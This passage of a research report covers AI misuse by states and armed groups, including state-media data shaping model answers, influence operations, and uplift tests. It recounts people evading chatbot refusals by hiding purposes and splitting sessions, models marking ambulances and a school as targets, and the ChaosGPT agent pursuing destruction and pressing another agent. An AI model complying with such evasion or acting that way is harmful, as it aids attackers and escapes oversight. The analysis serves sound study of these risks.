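The Board can't tell what caused the difference. When models advised against joining a protest in a restrictive country, they often mentioned the risk to the user, so some refusals may come from training meant to keep people safe. Whatever the cause, the refusals also affect people abroad, such as a Thai exile in Sydney who asks for a flyer.

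### State media in the training data

A government may be able to influence foreign models without contacting their developers. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies that tested this, five of them about China.

The researchers first searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text used for training, for passages that closely matched articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain leaders and political institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would not remove most of the material. Commercial models could also complete between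 3% and 10% of distinctive state media phrases from memory, which suggests that their training data included these phrases.

To test whether state-scripted news changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues used it to further train Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta with little Chinese in its original training data. After only 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but smaller effect. After 64,000 scripted articles, the model described China as a democracy, whereas the original called it an autocracy.

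Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. For questions about China, people who compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For other questions, the figure was about 50%. When an AI model judged the answers to questions about China, the figure was 84% for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus. The sixth study covered 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders. In countries where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language.

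These percentages measure how often one answer was more favourable, not by how much, so a slight difference in tone counts the same as calling an autocracy a democracy. The differences between languages could also have other causes, such as Chinese speakers writing more warmly about their country without being told to. The Llama experiment is better evidence of cause, but it used a small model and concentrated the state's articles at the end of training, where they may have more influence than if they were mixed in with the other training data as usual.

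Solomon Messing, one of the study's authors, reports that current models complete state media phrases at substantially higher rates than the models originally tested. The effect could be strongest in languages with little other text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur, so Uyghur speakers who want to read about the camps in Xinjiang in their own language may be especially exposed. Developers can filter out some of this material, as the makers of *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a European model, did with Russian state propaganda.

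### How far AI-written messages change opinions

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) measured what readers came to believe, which none of these audits did. In an experiment with 8,221 Americans, some read real propaganda articles from covert campaigns linked to Russia or Iran, and others read articles that GPT-3 had written to make the same points. About 24% of people who read no article agreed with the propaganda's claims, compared with 47% of those who read the originals and 44% of those who read GPT-3's versions. GPT-3, an early model, was therefore almost as persuasive as the propagandists and much cheaper to use.

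Conversations with AI models can also change people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. On average, views moved about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive combination of methods moved them about 16. For GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. But AI can also persuade people of true things. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) found that talking with a chatbot reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory they held by about 20%.

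These results are hard to apply to an authoritarian country. The participants read an article or had a short conversation and then returned to a free press, where they could hear the other side. Someone who has heard the official line at school and on television for 30 years may already believe most of it. But a chatbot that seems neutral might convince people who stopped believing the television long ago.

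### Recorded influence operations

Outside the laboratory, a propagandist first has to get people to read the message. In October 2026 OpenAI described two operations that had used ChatGPT, one from Russia and one from Iran.

The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operators also said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event. After the story reached the Polish press, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who profess to support Bandera from entering Poland, according to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The Record, a cybersecurity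 news site, reported that some of the operation's other claims spread far enough to draw official denials. OpenAI placed the operation in the second-highest of six impact categories, and it was the first operation OpenAI had put there, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian operation used seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The operation's AI-written comments on social media appeared to attract little attention. OpenAI found that across both operations, stories placed in established media reached more people than posts from fake accounts.

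AI explains only a small part of the Russian success. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and unwitting employees produced most of the research organisation's material. The reports are also poor evidence of impact, because the operators asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, noted that using AI to save work had helped get the operators caught.

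Other campaigns achieved less. A Russian campaign that used an invented "sovereignty" index favouring Russia appears to have reached relatively small audiences, according to OpenAI. In another case, a user asked ChatGPT for insults against the Chinese dissident Li Ying, and the model refused to write personal attacks, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). These records show what some operators did, but they come from OpenAI, which has an interest in showing that it catches abuse.

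### Keeping a chatbot on the official line

The main reason to think that chatbots could inform people under authoritarian rule despite the censorship is that nobody can check every answer a chatbot might give, the way an editor can check every page of a newspaper. Naseh and colleagues got past R1's censorship on about 98% of their samples, so the model could provide much more information than it normally does. Liu and colleagues used a program to reword requests that Chinese models had refused in English, and the models complied with 74.5% of them. Those requests were for help with authoritarian acts, such as manipulating an election, so the result is better evidence of weak refusals than of what a curious citizen could learn.

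Most people won't try dozens of wordings. Censorship can work by making information tiresome to find, even if a determined person can still get it. Persistence can also be risky. Pan and Xu found that Chinese services sometimes delete a whole conversation, and they mention that repeated blocked questions may lead to account suspension. Where a service has verified its users' identities, the attempts can be traced to a person. Downloading an uncensored version of R1 avoids these risks, but the full model needs far more computing power than a home computer has.

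Refusing too many questions could also leave the ruler less well informed. Liu and colleagues note that Chinese censors have tolerated some criticism because of what it reveals. The ruler might still get some of this information, since the company can record the questions its model refuses. Officials would learn a lot from a thousand blocked questions about unpaid wages in one city, as long as people keep asking.

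Whether users look elsewhere for an answer will depend partly on whether they notice the censorship. A student who gets an error message can see that someone is withholding an answer, and she may try other sources. If the chatbot instead gives her the false answer that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist, she may believe it.

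## Field evidence on how armed ideological groups use AI

Armed groups use some of the same chatbots that governments try to censor. How much more dangerous this makes them depends on what limited them before. The best-known case from before AI is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995.

### Aum Shinrikyo's money, scientists and failures

Aum had about 10,000 members in Japan and more in Russia, and some estimates put its wealth as high as $1 billion. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war, and the chemists and biologists among his followers worked on weapons. Aum tried biological weapons first but killed no one with them. Members spread what they believed was botulinum toxin in and around Tokyo, and in 1993 they released anthrax bacteria from one of their own buildings.

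Aum's chemists were more successful, killing eight people with the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the subway the following March. The cult had wanted to do far more, but the plant it built to produce about 70 tonnes of sarin never worked properly, and its plan to make 1,000 assault rifles produced one finished gun. A month after the subway attack, Timothy McVeigh, who had little money and hardly any help, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb.

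A chatbot that knew the subject might have told Aum's biologists why their anthrax harmed nobody, which they never worked out for themselves. The cult's other problems had little to do with knowledge. Leaks at the sarin plant made workers ill and led neighbours to complain. Asahara gave important jobs to his most devoted followers, who weren't always the most competent. When the cult learned that the police were about to raid it, it attacked the subway with what its chemists could make in a couple of days.

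### What former Boko Haram members describe

The most detailed evidence about an armed group that has AI comes from Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who has studied Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria, for almost a decade. The insurgency's two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with Islamic State, and JAS. Juelich interviewed 27 former members of the two factions face to face, most of them more than once, for a total of 57 interviews, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Juelich dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026.

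The group began using AI in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, according to Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror*. The former members named six products, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Before attacks, the group asked about explosives, tactics, and captured weapons that nobody could identify or get to work. During attacks, it asked how to adjust its tactics, and afterwards it asked what had gone wrong. One former fighter said his side had once sent 200 men on an attack and lost 60, but had learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," a former commander says in Homeland Security News Wire's extract from Juelich's article.

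Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves. They passed questions up to commanders or to a specialist AI unit, which consulted the chatbot and sent back the answer. According to Dnews' Greek news report *«Απλώς ρώτα το Grok»* ("Just ask Grok"), one former JAS commander described a unit of 23 people in a solar-powered workspace. HSToday reports that foreign jihadists trained selected ISWAP commanders in person between 2023 and 2025. The trainers brought laptops and taught the commanders how to get round a model's refusals. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session.

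This is very different from what researchers believed before. In June 2025, GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated, and gave ISWAP's video editing as an example. Researchers can see the videos on jihadist channels, but asking an AI about a captured gun leaves no public trace.

### How much of the improvement came from AI

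Former members may give a chatbot credit for improvements that had other causes. Juelich's interviewees said that their bombs became more powerful after they used AI for advice. But Modern Ghana reports that the foreign trainers came from places such as Iraq and Afghanistan, where jihadists have decades of experience with explosives, so the improvement may have come from the trainers. A commander who has lost 60 of 200 men also has good reason to send fewer next time, with or without a chatbot's advice.

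Interviewees may also have misremembered events. By Juelich's dates, someone who described events in 2023 was recalling them two or three years later. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives earlier dates for most of the interviews, which would shorten the gap. Some statements are also too sweeping to accept. One former jihadist said the group had received an answer to everything it asked, while others said that the models sometimes refused.

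The general picture is more reliable than the details. Former members of both factions described specialist units, although the factions are rivals and received their training through different contacts. Their accounts of refusals also have some outside support. Dnews reports that researchers from Tech Against Terrorism infiltrated an online forum for Islamic State supporters and found them teaching each other how to get round AI safeguards.

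Juelich doesn't claim to have measured how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities, or that any attack would have been impossible without AI. She didn't test whether the group's methods still work on newer models, though she notes that US government investigators got attack plans from four leading chatbots in a test reported in November 2026.

One story from the interviews can be compared with other records. Trenches around a Nigerian army base had stopped ISWAP fighters attacking on motorcycles, and commanders reportedly asked a chatbot how to adapt motorcycle-jumping techniques to cross them. Eighteen fighters reportedly died practising, eight mastered the jump, and a later assault got across the trenches. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) tentatively links this to an attack on the town of Kukawa on 25 November 2024. A Nigerian news report from the time describes fighters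 crossing trenches there, but it doesn't mention AI, and it says the state's governor praised the army for a "decisive defeat" of the attackers. If the link is right, the jump did happen, but the claim that a chatbot helped still depends on the interviews.

The story also illustrates a limit on what a chatbot can teach. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke distinguish explicit knowledge, which a manual can contain, from tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice. The chatbot could supply only explicit knowledge, and more than twice as many fighters died trying to gain the tacit knowledge as succeeded.

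Groups can also easily lose tacit knowledge. Broekaert and Clarke write that Islamic State's car bombs got worse towards the end of the battle of Mosul in 2017, mainly because so many of its skilled engineers had been killed. AI could reduce the damage from such losses, since a new engineer could get the explicit part of the knowledge from a chatbot within minutes. According to HSToday, Boko Haram's AI units similarly keep the group's skill in using AI from depending on any one member.

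### Rocket software in Yemen

Juelich's article also says that the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls northern Yemen, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code instead of a human software engineer to write guidance software for a rocket.

The original source, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), confirms most of this but describes a "cell of threat actors based in northern Yemen" without naming the Houthis. The National's *How Yemeni rebels used Anthropic's AI software* (2026) places the cell in Houthi-held territory, and Zee News' *Inside the Anthropic report* argues that the details point to the Houthis. That is probably right, because it would be hard to test-fire rockets in Houthi territory without the Houthis' consent, but it is an inference, and the cell's exact relationship to the movement is unknown.

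According to Anthropic, the cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing that code. Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, so the members hid what the software was for and split the work across sessions.

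They test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to ask why it had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that they produced a working weapon. It banned their accounts, but they had already built simulation software that runs without Claude.

The cell needed parts as well as software. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, notes that the Houthis' domestic weapons production depends on imported components at every level. The Jerusalem Post reports that Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons, found Iranian names instead of Houthi ones on missiles it examined, which suggests that the Houthis still rely on outside suppliers. AI may have done the work of a few engineers the cell would otherwise have hired, but the Houthis still had to smuggle in parts. They are also a large force, with an estimated 350,000 troops.

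### What Islamic State and al-Qaida networks write about AI

Both of the main jihadist movements use AI for propaganda, recruitment, security and planning. Homeland Security News Wire's *Al‑Qaida and the Islamic State Are Both Adopting AI* compares their propaganda, guides and strategic writings, and finds that they think about AI differently. Islamic State built its project around a caliphate that it had to both hold and display, so it rewards anyone who can produce a visible effect quickly. Al-Qaida plans to outlast a technologically superior enemy over a generation, and is more deliberate about new tools.

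As early as August 2023, a media outlet that supports Islamic State published advice on using ChatGPT safely. After Islamic State killed more than 130 people at a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a video bulletin in which an AI-generated newsreader described the attack. Broekaert and Clarke describe the argument that followed over whether believers could use a technology trained on the data of unbelievers. In later videos, supporters blurred the newsreader's face, apparently to respect a religious ban on imitating living beings.

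In June 2025 the magazine of Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan declared the use of AI a personal religious duty for every Muslim, but soon retracted the declaration as a mistake. The magazine's practical advice was shallow, such as a suggestion to ask a chatbot for ideas for a modest-fashion business. A detection tool classified one of its passages about the importance of AI as entirely AI-generated.

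Such publications are a poor guide to what the most dangerous members do. Broekaert and Clarke point out that Islamic State's supporters usually experiment first and official publications approve the results later. In the supporters' private chats, they found people trying to get help from chatbots with explosives and cyberattacks, though they couldn't tell whether anyone had succeeded. Some users preferred open-weight models on their own computers, because no company could report their questions to the police. Al-Qaida's patience doesn't make it harmless, because a movement that plans decades ahead can wait for more reliable tools.

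### Lower barriers without a sudden transformation

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (Subrahmanian, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, argues that AI will not transform terrorism overnight. Subrahmanian expects AI to make propaganda, recruitment, disinformation and planning easier, and to give governments better tools against terrorists. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, likewise told Modern Ghana that AI improves the capabilities groups already have and is less likely to produce new kinds of attack.

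Subrahmanian's report came out on 10 July 2026. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, Juelich's study appeared the same day, so he probably couldn't take it into account. The study would have added weapons to his list of uses and suggested faster adoption, since Boko Haram had formed AI units within about two years of first trying a chatbot. It would not have contradicted his main conclusion, because although some of the former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, the group actually used AI for bombs, guns and raids.

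Juelich and the CSIS report differ more over how urgent the problem is. Juelich argues that small gains can add up to a new capability. Her interviewees gave drones as an example, saying AI had played an important role in learning how to weaponize them. Broekaert and Clarke also expect small efficiencies to compound over time. A group that loses fewer men in each raid can carry out more raids, and after a few years may hold territory it could not have taken before.

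### Drones and the people who fly them

Most drones that armed groups fly use very little AI. An ordinary autopilot follows fixed rules to keep a drone level and fly it to given coordinates. A drone uses more AI when its software recognises a target in the camera's picture and steers towards it, though a person may still choose the target and approve the attack.

Mexican drug cartels are a useful comparison because they have no ideological cause but face similar practical problems. Cartel drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, Kempkey and colleagues report, and there were another 260 in the first half of 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, so chatbots can't explain most of that rise. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that what has spread so far is human skill. Cartel members have reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn how to fly drones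 in combat, though the attacks were already increasing before those reports.

Islamic State also built its drone programme in Iraq and Syria without a state sponsor, years before AI chatbots were available. Two analysts cited by Broekaert and Clarke suspect that JNIM, al-Qaida's affiliate in the Sahel region of Africa, now uses open-source AI models to modify its drones. The analysts base this on improvements in the drones' performance, but skilled people could have made these without AI, and Broekaert and Clarke say that more evidence is needed.

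In these records, a small team in Russia came closest to building a fully autonomous weapon. Anthropic believes they were freelancers and not a state body. They claimed to have received money from Russian state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. The team used Claude Code to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and give the command to detonate with no human involved. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of its code onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic does not report that any drone flew with it.

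If a few freelancers can get that far, a well-organised ideological group might too, but it may see little reason to try. Broekaert and Clarke note that terrorists may find simple drones more cost-effective, and a group that doesn't care whom it kills gains little from software that distinguishes between targets.

### More effective groups, with people still in charge

In the documented attacks, people chose the targets and carried out the violence. In Yemen, where the AI did the most skilled work, the cell's members decided what to build and gave each copy of Claude its job. An "autonomous powerful entity" can be read as a group that AI makes stronger or as an AI system that acts on its own, and these cases fit the first reading much better.

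These cases support only a modest version of the group reading, however. AI made strong groups somewhat more capable, but none of the cases shows it replacing members, money or a sponsor, or letting a dozen people do what once took an army. Boko Haram was already a large insurgency, and it got its trainers, laptops and help with paid subscriptions through Islamic State's network. If the Yemeni cell belonged to the Houthis, it had a large army and Iranian supplies behind it.

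Boko Haram's rules about access are also weak evidence against the machine reading, because leaders who won't let ordinary fighters use a chatbot are unlikely to release an AI agent they can't call back. But Boko Haram wants to rule territory, so its caution is a poor guide to what an apocalyptic cult like Aum would do with the same tools.

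## Tests of whether AI models help would-be attackers

Former Boko Haram fighters say their raids went better with AI, but nobody can repeat those raids without AI to see what difference it made. Researchers measure uplift directly with controlled trials, in which one randomly chosen group does a task with AI models and the internet, and another does the same task with only the internet.

Such trials are slow and expensive, so in most tests researchers only send harmful requests to models and judge whether the answers would help an attacker. They can compare dozens of models this way, but nobody tries to use the answers.

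### Grading a model's answers

In July 2026 the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism launched the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, the first test of this kind built around terrorism. It covered 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat* puts the number of graded responses at 2,339. According to the launch statement, Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), 57% of the responses were full refusals, and another 15% opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. About a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find.

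*Guardrails Under Test*, the organisation's own article about the benchmark, explains how graders assessed uplift. For each request, an automated search gathered what a competent person could find in public sources in a similar time, and the graders judged how much the model's answer added. For the most dangerous materials, they also considered accuracy, because a confident but wrong answer gives no uplift. On chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information.

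This is a better standard than counting refusals, but it can understate or overstate how much a model helps. The automated search collected and combined sources, which a novice would have to do alone, so the grades may understate the model's advantage over an ordinary search. A member of an armed group, however, may be able to ask an experienced bomb-maker, in which case the model adds less.

The overall figure of a third also depends on what the testers asked and which models they included. Models complied with 17% to 42% of requests depending on the user's stated purpose, even when the technical content was identical. Someone had removed the safeguards from two of the 27 models, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If every model received the same number of requests, and every answer from those two gave uplift, the figure for the other 25 would be about 28%.

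Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a lower bound because each test was a single question in English with no follow-up. A persistent user would probably get more out of the models, so this is reasonable as a claim about the models' output. But the results may not be a lower bound on how much an attacker would gain, because nobody tested whether the answers were enough to act on.

In a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, eight of ten chatbots helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses, according to ASIS International. In one example, ChatGPT gave maps of a high school campus to users interested in school violence. That is a serious failure, but if the same maps are on the school's website, they give an attacker little extra help, so it matters how a test defines help.

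Rankings of models can also change with the subject and with each new release. Anthropic's Claude was among the safest models in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark. But Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tested whether models would mark military targets in drone and satellite images, and Claude models were among the most willing. Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 73% of its responses to plain requests, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 71%, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. On satellite images, the figure for Claude Opus rose from 6% to 92% in the year between versions 4.5 and 5.5, while the figure for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%. Anthropic called the findings "not acceptable" and said it was adding safeguards.

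Opus 5.5 was willing to choose targets, but it made mistakes. NDTV reports that it marked ambulances, medical staff and civilians as targets. When the researchers gave it real satellite photographs of a school beside a military compound in Iran, it marked the school as a military target in 69% of responses.

### Attack plans from four chatbots

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, secretly tested whether a persistent user could get a whole attack plan from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok. Its investigators used two of the chatbots to plan a mass-casualty bombing and the other two to plan an attack on the electricity grid. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that each chatbot provided usable information, including specific targets and methods, in less than 12 hours. The investigators met refusals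 and other safeguards on every platform and got past them.

GAO checked its results more thoroughly than most such tests do. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that GAO staff researched the plans, visited sites and consulted experts, who confirmed that the attacks would have had an effect. But IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one suggested date did not match any scheduled event, and that other responses included inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers.

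MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, so it is less clear how much of each plan came from the chatbot. A trained investigator knows what to ask next and which answers to ignore, so a novice might have gotten a worse plan from the same chatbots.

GAO had no comparison group either. It says the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. IBTimes UK reports that when Anthropic objected that the test didn't measure any advantage over ordinary research, GAO replied that measuring a gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. The "weeks or months" figure is therefore an estimate, though a chatbot plausibly saves a lot of time. GAO also agreed that four tests are too few to draw statistical conclusions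 or rank the companies.

The test is stronger evidence that a low rate of bad answers doesn't make a chatbot safe. OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and said three fell short of its policies, but GAO maintained that ChatGPT had provided information that could be used in an attack. A user can ignore the refusals and assemble a plan from many answers that each look harmless. OpenAI says a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, refused the requests that had led to the three bad responses.

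### Finding people and guiding weapons

Some tests measure how well a model does a task on its own. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports the results of several such tests for military and intelligence work, which Anthropic built after finding people who were misusing Claude for surveillance and weapons development. The table compares the best model on each task with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

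| Task | Best model | Kimi K3 | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out where a photo was taken (typical error) | 37 km | 385 km | 151 km for top players of a location-guessing game |
| Working out where someone lives from a week of posts (typical error) | 20 km | 26 km | 727 km for always guessing New York |
| Writing software that steers a simulated drone to a vehicle (share of hits) | 20% | 1.6% | None |

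The typical error is the median, so half of the guesses were closer. The human players worked from different images and could look around the scene, so the comparison is rough. An error of 20 km is far too large to find someone's house. At least one model reliably placed 135 of the 1,697 people within a kilometre of home, and Anthropic thinks 23 of those were mostly lucky guesses. Most of the other 112 people had named a street, a student residence or somewhere similar in their posts.

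In another task, models had to work out which social media accounts belonged to the same person. The accounts were fictional and came from simulated protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. A typical set contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person around two and a half hours just to read. Claude Mythos Preview finished its analysis in about 11 minutes. An ideological group could use this ability to find a victim, or a secret police force to find protest organisers. The police would probably gain more, because they already hold data on millions of people.

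In the drone tests, Claude Opus 5 hit a brightly coloured parked car on 80% of its simulated attempts, but no model could reliably hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, taking evasive action or surrounded by decoys. Anthropic considers the scores a minimum, since the models had no internet access and no human to correct them. However, a real drone can fail in ways a simulation leaves out. Anthropic says it didn't measure uplift directly, and that many groups would still lack materials and manufacturing equipment. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in how dangerous open-weight rivals appear.

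### Controlled trials with novices

The most careful trials of uplift are in biology, because a novice who learned to make a dangerous virus could do far more harm than one who learned to make a bomb. In early 2024, trials by the RAND Corporation and OpenAI, in which people worked only on paper, found little or no uplift. Anthropic still judged in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) that its models did not substantially raise the risk to national security. Its later trials with Claude Opus 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards. Such trials often had only 8 to 10 participants.

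Two larger trials, both with models from mid-2025, produced very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background took turns working with and without AI models. The other 47 had scientific training and could program, and the researchers assigned each of them to work either with the models or without them. People with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four question sets that allowed a comparison, they also outscored experts without AI, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

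The models alone often did better than the novices using them. This suggests that the novices didn't use the models as well as they could have, and that someone could do well on the tests by copying an answer without understanding it.

Participants in a laboratory test can't succeed just by copying an answer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. The novices worked separately on five harmless tasks that represent the skills needed to make a virus. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks. Of the 77 people who could use AI models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

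That is no sign of uplift, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial like theirs would have detected it only about 36% of the time. They therefore looked at the tasks separately. The AI group succeeded more often in four of the five, and the clearest gain was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group. Combining the tasks in a statistical model, they estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could do anything from moderately lowering the success rate to more than doubling it.

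The difference between the trials makes sense if AI helps much more with explicit knowledge than with tacit knowledge. Both groups in the laboratory found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to handle equipment. But some of the difficulty came from the models, which often gave wrong answers on one of the central tasks. Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems make fewer such errors, so neither trial can show how much today's models would help.

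### From a plan to an attack

Planning is only the first stage of an attack. Suppose a plot has four stages (planning, obtaining materials, building and carrying out the attack), each with an invented 50% chance of success. The plot would succeed about 6% of the time. If AI made the planning certain to succeed, that chance would double to 12.5%. A grader who saw only the plan would call it perfect, even though seven out of eight plots would still fail.

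Even that doubling assumes that people whom AI helps through the first stage are as good at the later ones as everyone else. But someone who needed AI to make the plan may also be worse at building the device. In the laboratory trial, people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, but no more of them completed all three central tasks than people without it. That result may reflect this difference in skill, but chance could also explain it, because only nine people finished.

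Expert graders may overestimate uplift because they can fill gaps in a plan without noticing, while a novice may not realise that a step is missing. Experts can also be too optimistic about novices. Before the laboratory trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the central tasks, which was far too high for both.

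Tests may also underestimate uplift. The participants in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI and couldn't get help from anyone else, while an armed group can train specialists and let them work together. Trials with novices also leave out skilled people, who can recognise a wrong answer and may gain more from a right one. And a model can help a plot without revealing anything dangerous. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that encouragement and small corrections over a long conversation can push someone towards violence, which a test with single questions can't detect.

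Graders may also give too much weight to unusual weapons. Subrahmanian points out that guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Groups tend to keep using these weapons because they are dependable and a new weapon that fails wastes money and embarrasses the group. In the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but only about a third of those about acquiring firearms.

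## Tests and incidents of AI agents acting without their operators

An attacker who gets a plan from a chatbot still has to carry it out, whereas an AI agent released to act alone has to do that work without its operator. To become a lasting independent power, an agent would need money, computers to run on, the ability to keep running and copy itself, some protection against shutdown, and a way to affect the world. Agents have shown parts of each in tests or real incidents, but no known agent has combined them.

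### ChaosGPT

ChaosGPT was a GPT-4 agent instructed to destroy humanity. Its anonymous creator set it up in April 2023 with Auto-GPT, free software that let the model give itself tasks and carry them out in a loop. The agent's other four goals were to establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The creator posted videos of it at work.

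ChaosGPT searched the web for the most destructive weapons and found the Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested. It started a second agent, based on the weaker GPT-3.5, to help with the research. The second agent refused to discuss destructive weapons, and ChaosGPT failed to persuade it. ChaosGPT also posted tweets calling people selfish and destructive, until Twitter suspended the account.

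The agent could read about a bomb but had no way to get one, and GPT-4 couldn't plan far enough ahead to look for a more realistic route. Either the user or OpenAI could also have easily stopped the project at any moment, because every step was a request from the user's computer to OpenAI's model.

### The length of task an agent can complete

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it would take a skilled person. It estimates the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time.

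| Model | Released | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

The first four figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update finds that the best models can complete tasks that take people about a working week, roughly 600 times GPT-4's four minutes, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The individual figures are very uncertain. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model could already solve some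 of METR's hardest tasks.

Agents do worse on messier work than on METR's tasks, which mostly have answers that a computer can check. Faisal reports that no model met the standard on work that needs judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure was 35%. An agent working alone for months would face many such tasks, with nobody to restart it after a failure.

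### Money and computing power

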